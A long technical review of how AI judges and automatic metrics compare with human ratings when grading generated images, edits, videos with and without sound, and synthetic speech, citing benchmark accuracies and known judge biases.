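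*RubricRM* reports scores of 74.4% and 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hu and colleagues published the same scores for Gemini 3 Pro, so they may have been copied. Wizwand's benchmark tracker, *Text-to-image preference evaluation on MM-RewardBench T2I 2* (2026), lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1%, or 78.9% with rubrics generated from human choices, the method introduced in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*. If the listing is correct, the rubrics improved the score more than switching to the newer model did.

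However, differences of a few points between papers may come from the prompt and the scoring method. On image editing, Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.4% in *RubricRM* but 51.4% in *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Its score fell to 30.9% when Bai and colleagues had it score each edit separately. That is far below chance, probably because the model often gave both edits the same score and these ties counted as errors.

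### How far the judges are from people

Hu and colleagues compare these scores with human agreement of more than 90%. That figure, which also leaves out ties, covers only pairs on which people clearly agreed, so the comparison makes the judges look worse than they are. The company that supplied the raters also flagged disagreements, and its reviewers corrected judgments they considered unfounded. If Hu and colleagues calculated agreement after these corrections, as seems likely, the figure overstates how often people agree when they work independently.

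People agree less often on other image datasets. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% on their own dataset and 59.9% on its predecessor, HPDv2. Even 20 professional artists who compared 600 pairs reached 80% agreement. The best model judges' scores of 70% to 76% may therefore be closer to ordinary human agreement than the benchmark suggests. But these datasets use different pairs from the benchmark, and the judges would probably also score lower on pairs that people disagree about.

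The filter could also affect the judges' ranking, because it keeps pairs that only GPT-5 gets wrong but drops some that only Gemini 3 Pro gets wrong. If GPT-5 is the only one of the nine filtering models to choose wrongly, and does so in both orders, 16 of the 18 verdicts agree and the pair stays in. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't one of the nine, so if they all choose the same image in both orders, the pair is dropped even if Gemini 3 Pro would have chosen wrongly.

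This bias may explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 1.1 to 3.9 points over GPT-5 on the three filtered tasks. It can't explain the 9.3-point lead on reasoning, for which Hu and colleagues describe no such filter. GPT-5.4's results also show that being outside the nine doesn't guarantee a high score.

### Two images from the same model

Judges were less accurate when comparing two outputs from the same generator than outputs from different ones. On text-to-image, Gemini 3 Pro was right in 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. GPT-5 fell from 75.6% to 66.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B from 71.0% to 59.1%. Editing and interleaved answers showed the same pattern. This is probably because different generators often differ visibly in overall quality, while two outputs from one generator may differ only in a detail such as a hand or a missing object.

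The lower figure applies when a developer wants to pick the best of several images from one generator, or to train that generator. However, Hu and colleagues found that judges with higher benchmark scores also selected better outputs, so the ranking of judges is still useful for this purpose.

Prompts that require world knowledge were also difficult. A judge that doesn't know what a picture should contain can only judge how good it looks. On images made from prompts in WISE, a test of such knowledge, GPT-5 scored 66.2% and GPT-4o scored 52.3%. These figures are rough because the benchmark has only 111 pairs from WISE.

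### The preference for answers with pictures

In 297 of the reasoning pairs, one answer contained images and the other contained only text. The images were part of the reasoning, such as an enlarged detail of a photograph. The table combines Hu and colleagues' results for wrong answers and faulty reasoning.

| Judge | Correct when the better answer had images | Correct when the better answer was text only |
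|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 12% |

GPT-5 chose the answer with images in about 74% of these pairs, although that answer was better in only 48%. GPT-4.1 chose it 85% of the time when it was better and 88% of the time when it was worse, so its choice had almost nothing to do with quality. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about 43% of the time whether the answer with images was better or worse, so it did not have a strong bias toward images, although Hu and colleagues write that every judge did.

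The study doesn't establish the cause, but an enlarged detail may make an answer look carefully checked even when the detail is irrelevant. Using GPT-5 to compare a text-only assistant with one that draws sketches would therefore unfairly favor the second. Average accuracy can hide this bias, because easy successes on pairs where the mixed answer is better partly offset errors on pairs where the text-only answer is better. A test set for mixed answers should include many pairs of the second kind, with accuracy on them reported separately.

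Repeated runs don't remove a consistent preference like this one, and they add too little accuracy to justify the extra cost. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over up to nine runs, using 300 examples from each task. The GPT and Gemini models gained about one point at most, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 71.3% to 72.5%, and the Qwen3-VL models didn't improve at all.

### Why older scorers do well on older images

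HPSv2 led on generated images in Jin and colleagues' benchmark but is close to chance here. *RubricRM* tested the same graders on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and on GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 comparisons from 2024.

| Grader | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text to image |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| PickScore | 70.0% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 67.5% |
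| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | 74.1% | 72.0% |

PickScore beat GPT-5.4 by almost six points on the older images but lost by ten on the newer ones. Mislabelled pairs in GenAI-Bench don't explain its success there, because PickScore still led by 79.2% to 74.2% on a subset that three experts had relabelled.

The main reason is probably the training data. Ma and colleagues point out that the earlier scorers learned mostly from images made by Stable Diffusion and its variants. Those images often had obvious faults, such as deformed bodies, and a scorer could do well by detecting them. Newer generators make fewer such mistakes, so the better image may be the one with the right number of objects or correctly spelled text. CLIP-based scorers are poorly suited to judging these details if they shrink the whole image to a few hundred pixels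 across.

*HPSv3++* (2026) directly tested the effect of newer training data by collecting human choices between images from Qwen-Image, a generator absent from HPSv3's training data. A version of HPSv3 rebuilt on Qwen3-VL picked the image that followed the prompt better in 67.4% of the test pairs. Further training on the new choices raised this to 79.8%, while accuracy on the older HPSv3 test data fell by only about one point. The test pairs came from the same generator as the new training data, so the gain might be smaller on another generator.

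The spread of the scores was also a warning sign, and measuring it required no human labels. For images made from the same prompt, the original HPSv3's scores had an average standard deviation of 3.53 for the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 2.79 for Qwen-Image. After the new training, the spread for Qwen-Image rose to 5.63, while the spread for Stable Diffusion barely changed. If a scorer gives nearly the same score to every image from a new generator, developers should therefore compare its scores with human judgments before using it.

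The benchmark's design also lowers the old scorers' results, because it leaves out easy pairs and more than half of its image pairs come from a single generator. But a small specialist model, RubricRM-Gen-9B, still does well on it. It writes a weighted rubric for each prompt before scoring the two images. Its training data included the EvalMuse collection, which is also the source of 390 of the benchmark's 1,000 text-to-image prompts, so familiarity may have helped.

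### Image editing

EditReward, a scorer released in 2025, is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further on more than 200,000 pairs of edited images. On the benchmark's single-image edits, it scored 67.2%, up from 57.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this training. Qwen3-VL-32B, a judge more than four times EditReward's size, scored about the same, at 66.4%. GPT-5 scored higher, at 74.3%.

EditReward performs about as well as general-purpose models on some other tests, but not all. On a benchmark from EditScore's developers, who make a rival scorer, *RubricRM* measured 78.3% for EditReward, 78.8% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 74.6% for GPT-5.4. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), EditReward averaged 0.56 and Qwen3-VL-32B 0.58, although EditReward's average omits visual consistency, one of the three criteria. But when *RubricRM* used pairs from EditReward's own benchmark, EditReward chose correctly in only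 56.5% of them, compared with 68.4% for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B.

A larger specialist model isn't necessarily better. Bai and colleagues tested the 72-billion-parameter version of EditScore on Hu and colleagues' edits, and it reached 53.3%. Their nine-billion-parameter model, which writes criteria for each edit before scoring it, reached 58.2%. Both models score each edit separately, so ties may have lowered their results.

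RubricRM-Edit-9B, which compares the two edits directly, scored 75.4%, slightly above the 74.9% listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This smaller model learned from rubrics and scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to explain the human choice it was given for each pair. The developers discarded examples whose scores contradicted that choice. The smaller model could therefore learn human preferences that Gemini would not have predicted by itself.

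Agreement with people also depends on the type of edit. GPT-5's judgments matched people's 83.3% of the time on edits that add a lot of lettering, such as turning a product photo into a poster, but 71.1% of the time on edits that combine two or three pictures. A judge can identify a misspelled word as an error, but there may be several good ways to combine three pictures. These multi-image edits make up 178 of the 1,000 pairs, and EditReward was trained only on single-image edits. A developer could use EditReward to sort large numbers of simple edits cheaply, but would need a general judge or people for the rest.

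## Grading video, with and without sound

A generated video can go wrong in ways a still image can't. Colours can flicker, a figure can freeze or jerk, water can flow uphill, and a sound can come before the action that causes it. A video judge therefore has to check at least the match to the prompt, visual defects, motion, physical plausibility and, if there is sound, whether it is in sync with the picture. Developers have specialist metrics for most of these, but there is no standard formula for physical plausibility.

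### How the specialist metrics work

ViCLIP and ImageBind measure how well a video matches its prompt by converting each to a list of numbers and comparing the lists, as CLIPScore does for images. ImageBind also converts sound to a list that can be compared with those for pictures and text, so it can measure how well the soundtrack matches the prompt or the picture. Liang and colleagues note that these scores tend to be high when a clip contains the right objects, even if events happen in the wrong order.

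One common metric for visual defects checks whether the subject looks the same from frame to frame. Motion metrics use optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Neither kind of metric can distinguish an intended change from a fault. For example, Liang and colleagues show a Sora 2 clip, of an ancient Egyptian spaceship over a desert, that freezes partway through. Optical flow then drops, as it would in a scene meant to be still.

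Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how realistic a set of clips looks. A network converts each clip into a list of numbers, and the metric compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the generated clips (g) with those of a reference set (r):

FVD = |μ_r − μ_g|² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

The covariance describes how the clips in a set vary, so a single clip doesn't have one and FVD can't score it. Measuring the clip's distance from the reference mean instead wouldn't work, because an unusual clip can still be good. FVD also doesn't use the prompt. In the Omni-Judge study, FVD was 1,076 for Sora 2 and 1,039 for Veo 3, where lower is better, which matches the students' preference for Veo 3's video quality. The equivalent metric for sound was also better for Veo 3, at 7.5 compared with 11.3 for Sora 2, but the students preferred Sora 2's audio quality.

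AV-Align and Synchformer are two metrics of how well sound and picture are synchronized. AV-Align measures how often peaks in the motion coincide with sudden onsets in the sound. Synchformer is a network trained to estimate how far the sound is ahead of or behind the picture, and a clip scores well if the estimate is near zero. Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested both on 75 real clips by delaying the sound by increasing amounts. A perfect metric's score would fall with each increase in delay, giving a Kendall's tau of 1. Synchformer reached 0.84 and AV-Align 0.21. But when they shuffled pieces of the soundtrack, Synchformer reached only 0.27. It is good at detecting a constant delay, but a generated clip may have other faults, such as a missing or wrong sound.

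### What the Omni-Judge study found

More than 70% of the 300 prompts in Liang and colleagues' study have fewer than 20 words. Qwen3-Omni graded the 600 clips on nine criteria, with a separate instruction for each and only the inputs that criterion needed. For example, it judged timing without the prompt and the pleasantness of the sound without the picture.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the scores from the six PhD students. Where the study tested several metrics, the table shows the one with the highest correlation, which makes the metrics look slightly better than they are.

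| Criterion | Sora 2: judge | Sora 2: best metric | Veo 3: judge | Veo 3: best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture matches prompt | 0.148 | 0.091 (ViCLIP) | 0.079 | 0.107 (ViCLIP) |
| Sound matches prompt | 0.345 | 0.165 (ImageBind) | 0.259 | 0.294 (ImageBind) |
| Sound matches picture | 0.121 | 0.209 (ImageBind) | 0.160 | 0.316 (ImageBind) |
| Prompt, picture and sound fit together | 0.151 | 0.090 (ImageBind) | 0.223 | 0.280 (ImageBind) |
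| Timing of sound and picture | 0.156 | 0.220 (Synchformer) | 0.050 | 0.286 (Synchformer) |
| Video quality | 0.021 | 0.081 (subject consistency) | −0.042 | 0.087 (motion score) |
| Visual appeal | 0.219 | 0.351 (Aesthetic Predictor) | 0.089 | 0.042 (Aesthetic Predictor) |
| Audio quality | 0.181 | none for single clips | 0.103 | none for single clips |
| Pleasantness of sound | 0.285 | 0.306 (AudioBox) | 0.149 | 0.324 (AudioBox) |

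According to the paper's summary, the judge excels at three tasks: matching sound to prompt, matching picture to prompt, and judging whether sound, picture and prompt all fit together. It led on all three tasks for Sora 2 but on none for Veo 3. With 300 clips, chance can move a correlation by about 0.11 in either direction. The judge's lead at matching sound to prompt on Sora 2 is probably real, and so is Synchformer's lead on timing for Veo 3. ImageBind's lead at matching sound to prompt on Veo 3 could easily be due to chance, and it nearly disappears with Kendall's tau (0.229 against 0.224).

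The metrics aren't dependable either. Higher motion scores went with slightly better video quality ratings for Veo 3 (a correlation of 0.087) but worse ones for Sora 2 (−0.201).

All the correlations are low, partly because many scores are near the top of the scale. The judge averaged 4.82 on how well Sora 2's pictures matched the prompt. Because it used only whole numbers, it must have given at least 81% of the clips a 5. The human scores are probably noisy too. Every published human average could be a whole-number total divided by 300, which suggests that each clip had one human score rather than an average over six people.

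On timing, the students gave Sora 2 an average of 3.41 and Veo 3 an average of 3.60, while the judge gave them 4.37 and 4.27. The students found plenty of faults, so bunching doesn't explain the judge's poor results. The judge apparently missed many of the mismatches. It was 1.3 to 1.6 points stricter than the students on how well the sound matched the prompt, yet it ranked clips best on that measure.

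### Why more frames did not steadily help

Liang and colleagues suspected that the judge saw too few frames to detect brief faults, so they varied the frame rate when it graded video quality and timing. They also compared the ordinary version of Qwen3-Omni with the version that reasons at length. On video quality, the reasoning version did best at three frames a second, with correlations of 0.132 for Sora 2 and 0.048 for Veo 3. At that rate, the ordinary version reached 0.031 for Sora 2. On timing, the reasoning version's best result for Veo 3 was 0.102, at five frames a second. For Sora 2, the paper gives the best rate for timing as five frames a second in one passage and two in another.

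Their explanation is that Qwen3-Omni's developers trained it at low frame rates to save tokens, so it may not have learned to use small differences between neighbouring frames. Some of the unevenness may also be chance, since most of the changes are no larger than the margin of error. Even at five frames a second, the frames are 200 milliseconds apart, which is coarse for checking whether lips match speech. More frames won't necessarily improve the verdicts, so developers should test several rates on clips with human ratings.

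### Later studies of clips with sound

Four studies from the second half of 2026 compared both Qwen3-Omni and Synchformer with human judgments, and each also trained its own judge. *Beyond Time Shifts* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ten models to add sound to 2,267 real videos, and annotators chose the better-matched soundtrack in each pair. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,150 pairs of clips that people had compared for overall preference. *AVC-Reward* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 706 samples, each scored by three people on story, timing and matching details. *SyncReward* (Guan, Ba and colleagues, 2026) tested only timing, on 1,000 clips rated by professionals.

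The table shows how often each judge ranked a pair the same way people did. Random guessing would score 50%. The last four rows come from Guan and colleagues, who separated the clips by type of sound.

| What people judged | Qwen3-Omni | Synchformer | Judge trained for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match of generated sound to real video | 61.4% | 61.2% | 72.4% |
| Overall preference | 57.8% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
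| Consistency of sound and picture | 54.8% | 52.1% | 58.6% |
| Timing of speech | 64.6% | 60.4% | 85.1% |
| Timing of single actions, such as impacts | 60.6% | 67.9% | 79.9% |
| Timing of musical instruments | 59.1% | 61.9% | 79.3% |
| Timing of environmental sounds | 71.2% | 70.7% | 85.9% |

These results confirm that an untuned Qwen3-Omni is a weak judge of whether sound matches picture, but Synchformer's advantage on timing is less general than the Omni-Judge study suggests. Synchformer was clearly better on impacts, where there is a definite moment to match, but Qwen3-Omni did slightly better on speech.

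Sparse frames are probably not the only reason Qwen3-Omni judges timing badly. After Guan and colleagues trained it on their 80,000 rated clips, it scored between 77.1% and 82.9% on the four types of sound, so its inputs apparently carry more information about timing than the untuned model uses. Their own judge, with only 1.6 billion parameters, did even better. It first learned to match half-second pieces of sound and picture from the same moment, and to reject pieces from other moments in the same clip. This training is closer to judging timing than answering questions about what a video contains.

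However, trained judges may not transfer to new material. Qian and colleagues' judge scored 72.4% on their own test but only 51.2% to 58.5% on Guan and colleagues' clips and 50.2% on Wu and colleagues' samples. It was trained on real videos with generated sound, while most of the newer clips have generated pictures as well. Goncalves, Mathur and colleagues (2024) trained an older metric, *PEAVS*, on viewers' ratings of nine kinds of timing error, and it scored only 45.0% to 56.5% on Guan and colleagues' clips. The newest judge's training and test clips came from the same eight generators, so it may also score below its 79% to 86% on clips from others.

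Wu and colleagues explain why timing metrics work poorly on finished videos. A soundtrack may mix footsteps, which should match the picture, with music and narration, which need not, but Synchformer estimates one delay for the whole mixture. Their judge, AVC-Reward, lists the sounds and the visible events separately, classifies each sound's role, and then checks the sounds against the events. It agreed with people on only 58.6% of pairs, or 72.8% of pairs whose human scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 54.2% and 61.6%, and people agreed with each other on 75.6% and 92.0%. People's rankings of the clips had a Spearman correlation of only 0.497 with each other, which makes the low correlations in the Omni-Judge study less surprising.

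As with images, judges do worse when both clips come from the same generator. In Huang and colleagues' pilot tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of pairs with a clear gap in quality but only 60% of pairs from the same generator. Synchformer scored 61.5% on a similar set of easy pairs and 46.8% on a similar set of hard ones. Averaging the standardised scores of seven metrics gave 58.7% over all pairs, about the same as Qwen3-Omni alone, so the metrics don't seem to make up for each other's weaknesses.

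*AVENUE* (2026), a test of edited video with sound, reports better results for Qwen3-Omni. The model agreed with 13 annotators on 67.0% of pairs. The annotators agreed with each other on 71.1%, which isn't especially high. Another omni-modal judge, Audio-Visual-Flamingo, agreed with them on 56.8%. The edits may have differed more visibly than the clips in the other studies. The result supports using Qwen3-Omni to compare editing systems, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can detect a sound that comes 200 milliseconds late.

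### Trained judges for silent video

Judges for silent video have had longer to develop. *VideoScore* (2024) reached 78.5% on the video pairs in GenAI-Bench, 11.4 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its successor, *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), writes an analysis before giving scores from 1 to 5 for visual quality, match to the prompt, and consistency with physics and common sense. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was trained on about 27,000 clips from more than 20 generators. In the second stage of training, it received the full reward for matching all three human scores exactly, a partial reward if some were one point off, and nothing if any was off by two.

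On 500 held-out clips, VideoScore2 matched the human score exactly 44.4% of the time, 5.9 percentage points better than the previous best judge. It was within one point 90.8% of the time, but this is a lenient measure, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. The Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.60.

Some of the labels also combine human and model scores. He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 score clips after reading the annotators' comments but not their scores. When its score differed from the human one by two points, they averaged the two. This happened for about one score in seven in the sample they reported.

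VideoScore2 also turns its whole-number scores into decimals, so that it can rank clips with the same score. As published, the formula multiplies the most likely score by its probability. If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 70% and a 5 the other 30%, the clip gets 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which is lower than a clip would get if the judge were certain it was a 3. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would give 4.3. Developers who rank clips with VideoScore2 should check which calculation the software uses.

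The way a judge produces its score can matter more than its size. Qian and colleagues trained the same small omni-modal model in several ways to judge how sound matched video. It ordered 56.2% of pairs correctly when it wrote the score as text, and 71.1% when an added output layer returned a number and training used only the order of the clips. *Think, then Score* (2026) takes a similar approach to silent video by separating the written reasoning from the scoring.

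Many of these judges are tested on VideoGen-RewardBench, which has about 25,000 human-labelled pairs made from 4,691 videos. People chose the better clip for visual quality, motion, match to the prompt, and overall. The benchmark came with VideoReward, a judge that scores the first three separately. Huang and colleagues tested VideoReward, under the name VideoAlign, on clips with sound. It agreed with people's overall preference in 54.3% of pairs, and in 48.4% of those from newer commercial generators. UnifiedReward scored highest on the silent clips in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, at 79.8%. The tests differ too much to rank the two judges, but a judge that doesn't process audio is a poor choice when sound influences people's preference.

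*IsoVRBench* (2026) makes worse versions of clips by known methods, such as using a weaker generator or reusing frames, and tests whether judges prefer the better version. In the two tests with reused frames, the median trained judge was right 39.8% and 47.7% of the time, compared with 93% and 100% for people. Judges that sample two frames a second, as VideoScore2 does, may miss a brief repetition, and a repeated frame can look sharp. A simple program that counts nearly identical neighbouring frames could catch many such faults before the clip reaches a judge.

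People agreed far less when the difference was subtle. When raters in the same study compared the outputs of three similar generators, repeated passes over the same pairs matched only 59.4% of the time. A trained judge with 60% accuracy on such pairs may be near the highest accuracy that can be measured with these labels, but 40% on reused frames is a clear failure.

Judging text answers about a video is a separate task and needs its own tests. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) covers perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises it for showing each pair in only one order and for using short answers, averaging 104 tokens. The newer paper's answers average 1,143 tokens and include the reasoning, so a judge has more claims to check against the video.

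### Judging whether events are physically possible

A physical error can be easy to see but hard to detect by formula. A judge has to compare what happens in the video with what should happen. Liang and colleagues give two examples of Qwen3-Omni detecting such errors, a car that flipped over when a wheel came off and cola that sprayed from the bottom of a bottle instead of the opening. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the judge would succeed.

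*PhysicsLENS* (2026) is a broader test of ten open vision-language models on 439 human-labelled videos. It measures the chance that a model scores a plausible video above an implausible one, so guessing gives 0.5. Many models scored close to 0.5 when asked directly whether a video was physically plausible. Qwen3-VL-32B reached only 0.55 even on videos where the relevant physics was visible. Asking about specific physical errors improved the results for eight of the ten models.

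Judges seem to do better still when the question is whether a particular event happened. In *AxE* (2026), a test of models that simulate environments as video, the judge Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro matched people's answers on 87% of 578 such checks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the roughly 54% agreement expected by chance, was 0.72. The videos and models differ from those in *PhysicsLENS*, so the wording of the questions can't explain the whole gap. But both results support breaking "Is this realistic?" into questions such as "Does the cup fall after the hand lets go?"

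Another option is to train a judge for the purpose. *WBench* (2026) uses a version of Qwen3-VL-30B trained on about 6,000 generated videos, each rated by three people for realism and plausibility. The judge samples only two frames a second, and its single score also covers the video's general appearance.

Combining appearance and plausibility in one label can favour the less plausible clip. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) has about 6,000 pairs for testing whether judges recognise failures of reasoning about the world. Its human score weights reasoning at 0.4, and consistency over time and visual appeal at 0.3 each. Suppose one clip scores 3, 4 and 5 on these criteria, and another scores 5, 3 and 3. The first wins by 3.9 to 3.8, although people rated its reasoning two points lower. Developers who want a judge of physical plausibility should therefore test it against human ratings for that criterion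 alone.

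## Grading speech, music and other sound

In one example from *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, a user says, "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house." A good assistant responds with excitement if the user sounds happy and asks what the problem is if the user sounds angry. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a judge that reads only the transcript can't determine which reply is better. In another example, the same request for help with buying shares comes from either an adult or a child.

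*Paralinguistic cues* are information in how something is said, such as tone, pace or emphasis. A transcript leaves them out, along with accents, background noise and glitches in synthetic speech.

### Four ways to grade speech

The simplest method is to transcribe the speech and have a language model grade the text. This is enough when only the content matters, such as whether a spoken answer gives the right date. But the judge will miss a bored or robotic voice, and it may lower the speaker's grade for transcription errors.

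A *speech-quality predictor* is a small network that estimates how listeners would rate a clip. Developers train it on recordings that people have scored, usually from 1 to 5. A recording's average score is its mean opinion score, or MOS. UTMOS, DNSMOS and NISQA are common predictors, and Audiobox Aesthetics gives four scores, including production quality and enjoyment. These predictors use only the audio, not the text that the speaker was supposed to read.

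An audio-language model takes in sound and written instructions, so it can grade whatever the developer describes. But it can also base its grade on the words alone, not on how they sound. A *staged judge* is meant to prevent this. Separate models transcribe the words and describe the emotion and tone in writing, and a text model then grades that written description.

### Judging how natural speech sounds

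Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compared predictors and audio-language models in *SpeechJudge*. They collected 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips and had 69 annotators choose the more natural one. They tested judges on 1,000 pairs on which all the annotators agreed. The "expressive" pairs imitate emotional, accented or whispered speech and video-game characters.

| Judge | Type | Ordinary speech | Expressive speech | All pairs |
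|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | predictor | 54.0% | 53.5% | 53.7% |
| DNSMOS | predictor | 61.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Audiobox, enjoyment score | predictor | 69.3% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | general model | 62.0% | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o Audio | general model | 71.5% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general model | 73.5% | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| SpeechJudge-GRM | trained judge | 79.0% | 76.0% | 77.2% |

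The best general models beat every predictor, mostly because they did better on expressive speech. SpeechJudge-GRM is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B trained on the human choices, which raised its accuracy by almost 17 points. A majority vote over ten runs raised it further, to 79.4%. Its remaining errors often involve trade-offs, such as between a clean but robotic clip and a lively but slightly noisy one.

All these figures would probably be lower on a random sample, because the annotators agreed fully on only 51.5% of the original pairs. The annotators were professional raters in China who agreed more often on Chinese speech than on English. Newer versions of the general models in the table may do better.

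Zhang and colleagues also tried programs that detect faked recordings, assuming that the clip less likely to be fake would sound more natural. One detector matched human choices on only 38.3% of pairs. Reversing its choices would have given 61.7%, slightly better than the best predictor, so a developer should check a borrowed metric against human choices before assuming that a higher score is better.

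*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared predictors with GPT-4o Audio on three older sets of rated speech, and the predictors did better. GPT-4o Audio received four worked examples with each pair.

| Judge | English, naturalness | Mandarin, noisy speech | Thai, pronunciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 77.5% | 71.5% | 53.5% |
| MOSANET+ | 85.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 71.0% | 74.5% | 64.0% |
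| Two new human raters | 71.0% | 78.0% | 77.5% |

Both predictors beat the new raters on English, probably because the reference labels average many listeners' ratings and any one listener differs from that average. The English pairs were also easy, since Manakul and colleagues kept only those whose average ratings differed by more than one point out of five. Zhang and colleagues point out that predictors learned mostly from older synthetic speech, and newer generators make fewer of the faults they learned to detect. Small image scorers similarly lost accuracy on newer images.

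### Which faults each method detects

In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer general models on specific speech errors, such as a wrong consonant, a misplaced pause or a cheerful voice for sad news. They made 860 clips, and for each kind of error, half the clips had it and half did not. Three linguists checked every clip.

All the predictors detected inserted glitches, but none detected wrong sounds within words. For glitches, Audiobox's scores had correlations of up to 0.61 with the linguists' labels, while the predictors' correlations for wrong sounds ranged from −0.11 to 0.03. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.51 on wrong sounds when it had the transcript and a list of all ten kinds of error. The older Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.40. Half the clips were correct, so a correlation of 0.51 means that Gemini 3.5 Flash's yes-or-no verdicts were right at most 76% of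 the time.

A developer could use a predictor to find glitches and a general model given the transcript to find mispronounced words, but neither is thorough. When Bamgbose and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni to grade each kind of error, it gave nearly every clip full marks. They had made the errors deliberately strong, so a judge that misses them is likely to miss subtler ones in ordinary use.

Some properties of audio don't need a judge. Manakul and colleagues asked GPT-4o Audio which of two clips had faster speech. It was right 46.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for people. In 49.2% of the pairs, it chose whichever clip came second in both orders. The correct answers came from dividing the number of speech sounds by the length of the clip, which a developer can do without a language model.

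How the clips are presented can also affect accuracy. When Manakul and colleagues joined two clips into one recording, GPT-4o Audio's accuracy at judging whether two pronunciations of a word matched rose from 46.0% to 66.0%. Adding a correct transcript also improved accuracy on pronunciation, but lowered it on speed and on whether two clips had the same speaker.

General models are better at ranking whole systems. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 13 voice assistants on 82 spoken instructions, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.91 when Manakul and colleagues ran separate judges for content, delivery and sound quality and took a majority vote. But when people thought two spoken answers were equally good, the judges tended to pick the longer one. This bias has little effect on a ranking if all the systems give answers of similar length, but it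 could raise the rank of a system that pads its answers.

### Testing whether a judge uses tone

A judge can agree closely with people without using the voice, since the words alone often make one reply look better. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) therefore keep the words fixed and change only the tone, a method they call a *counterfactual audit*. A judge that uses tone has to change its verdict when the tone changes.

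In one item, a user asks for a seven-day weather forecast for New York, and the assistant describes the week in general terms. The user then asks for the average temperature. The assistant gives a range for each day, and the user says "Thank you."

This conversation has two recordings. In one, the user starts happy but already sounds sad when asking about the temperature, so the vague forecast probably caused the disappointment. In the other, the user sounds sad only in the final thanks, which suggests that the temperature ranges were the problem. One possible reply apologises for the general forecast, and the other apologises for giving ranges instead of averages.

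The judge receives one recording at a time, along with both replies. If it ignores the voice, it has the same information for both recordings and no basis for choosing differently. A judge that always prefers the apology for the forecast is right about one recording and wrong about the other, so it scores 50%.

When a judge fails, two further tests help to find the cause:

- **Hearing.** The judge labels the user's emotion in each turn. For the recording with the early disappointment, the right answer is happy, sad, sad.
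- **Choosing.** The judge reads the transcript with the correct emotions written in and picks a reply, without any audio.

If the judge passes both tests but still picks the wrong reply from the audio, it has failed to combine the two skills. In a separate *matching* test, the judge receives both recordings and both replies and must pair them. Having both recordings makes the difference in tone obvious, but a judge in normal use has only one.

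Miller and colleagues used 378 single-turn items, in which the user speaks once, and 1,000 multi-turn items like the weather example. The table gives the single-turn results with a prompt to consider only tone of voice. Guessing would score 50% in every column. In the "own labels" column, the judge read a transcript labeled with the emotions it had reported in the hearing test.

| Judge | Hearing | Choosing | Judging from audio | Judging from own labels | Matching |
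|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5% | 96.6% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2% | 96.6% | 58.7% | 77.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 94.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5% | 95.5% | 59.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 67.1% | 89.7% | 58.4% | 63.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 92.6% | 53.8% | 56.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7% | 96.0% | 55.4% | 56.2% | 54.9% |
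| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Voxtral Small | 61.1% | 83.3% | 53.2% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 57.4% | 84.7% | 47.1% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 54.1% | 78.1% | 48.7% | 53.8% | 49.2% |

The GPT models' main weakness was recognising emotion from audio, which they could barely do. When given the emotion, they nearly always chose the right reply. The Gemini models recognised emotion fairly well but lost accuracy when they had to both recognise it and choose a reply.

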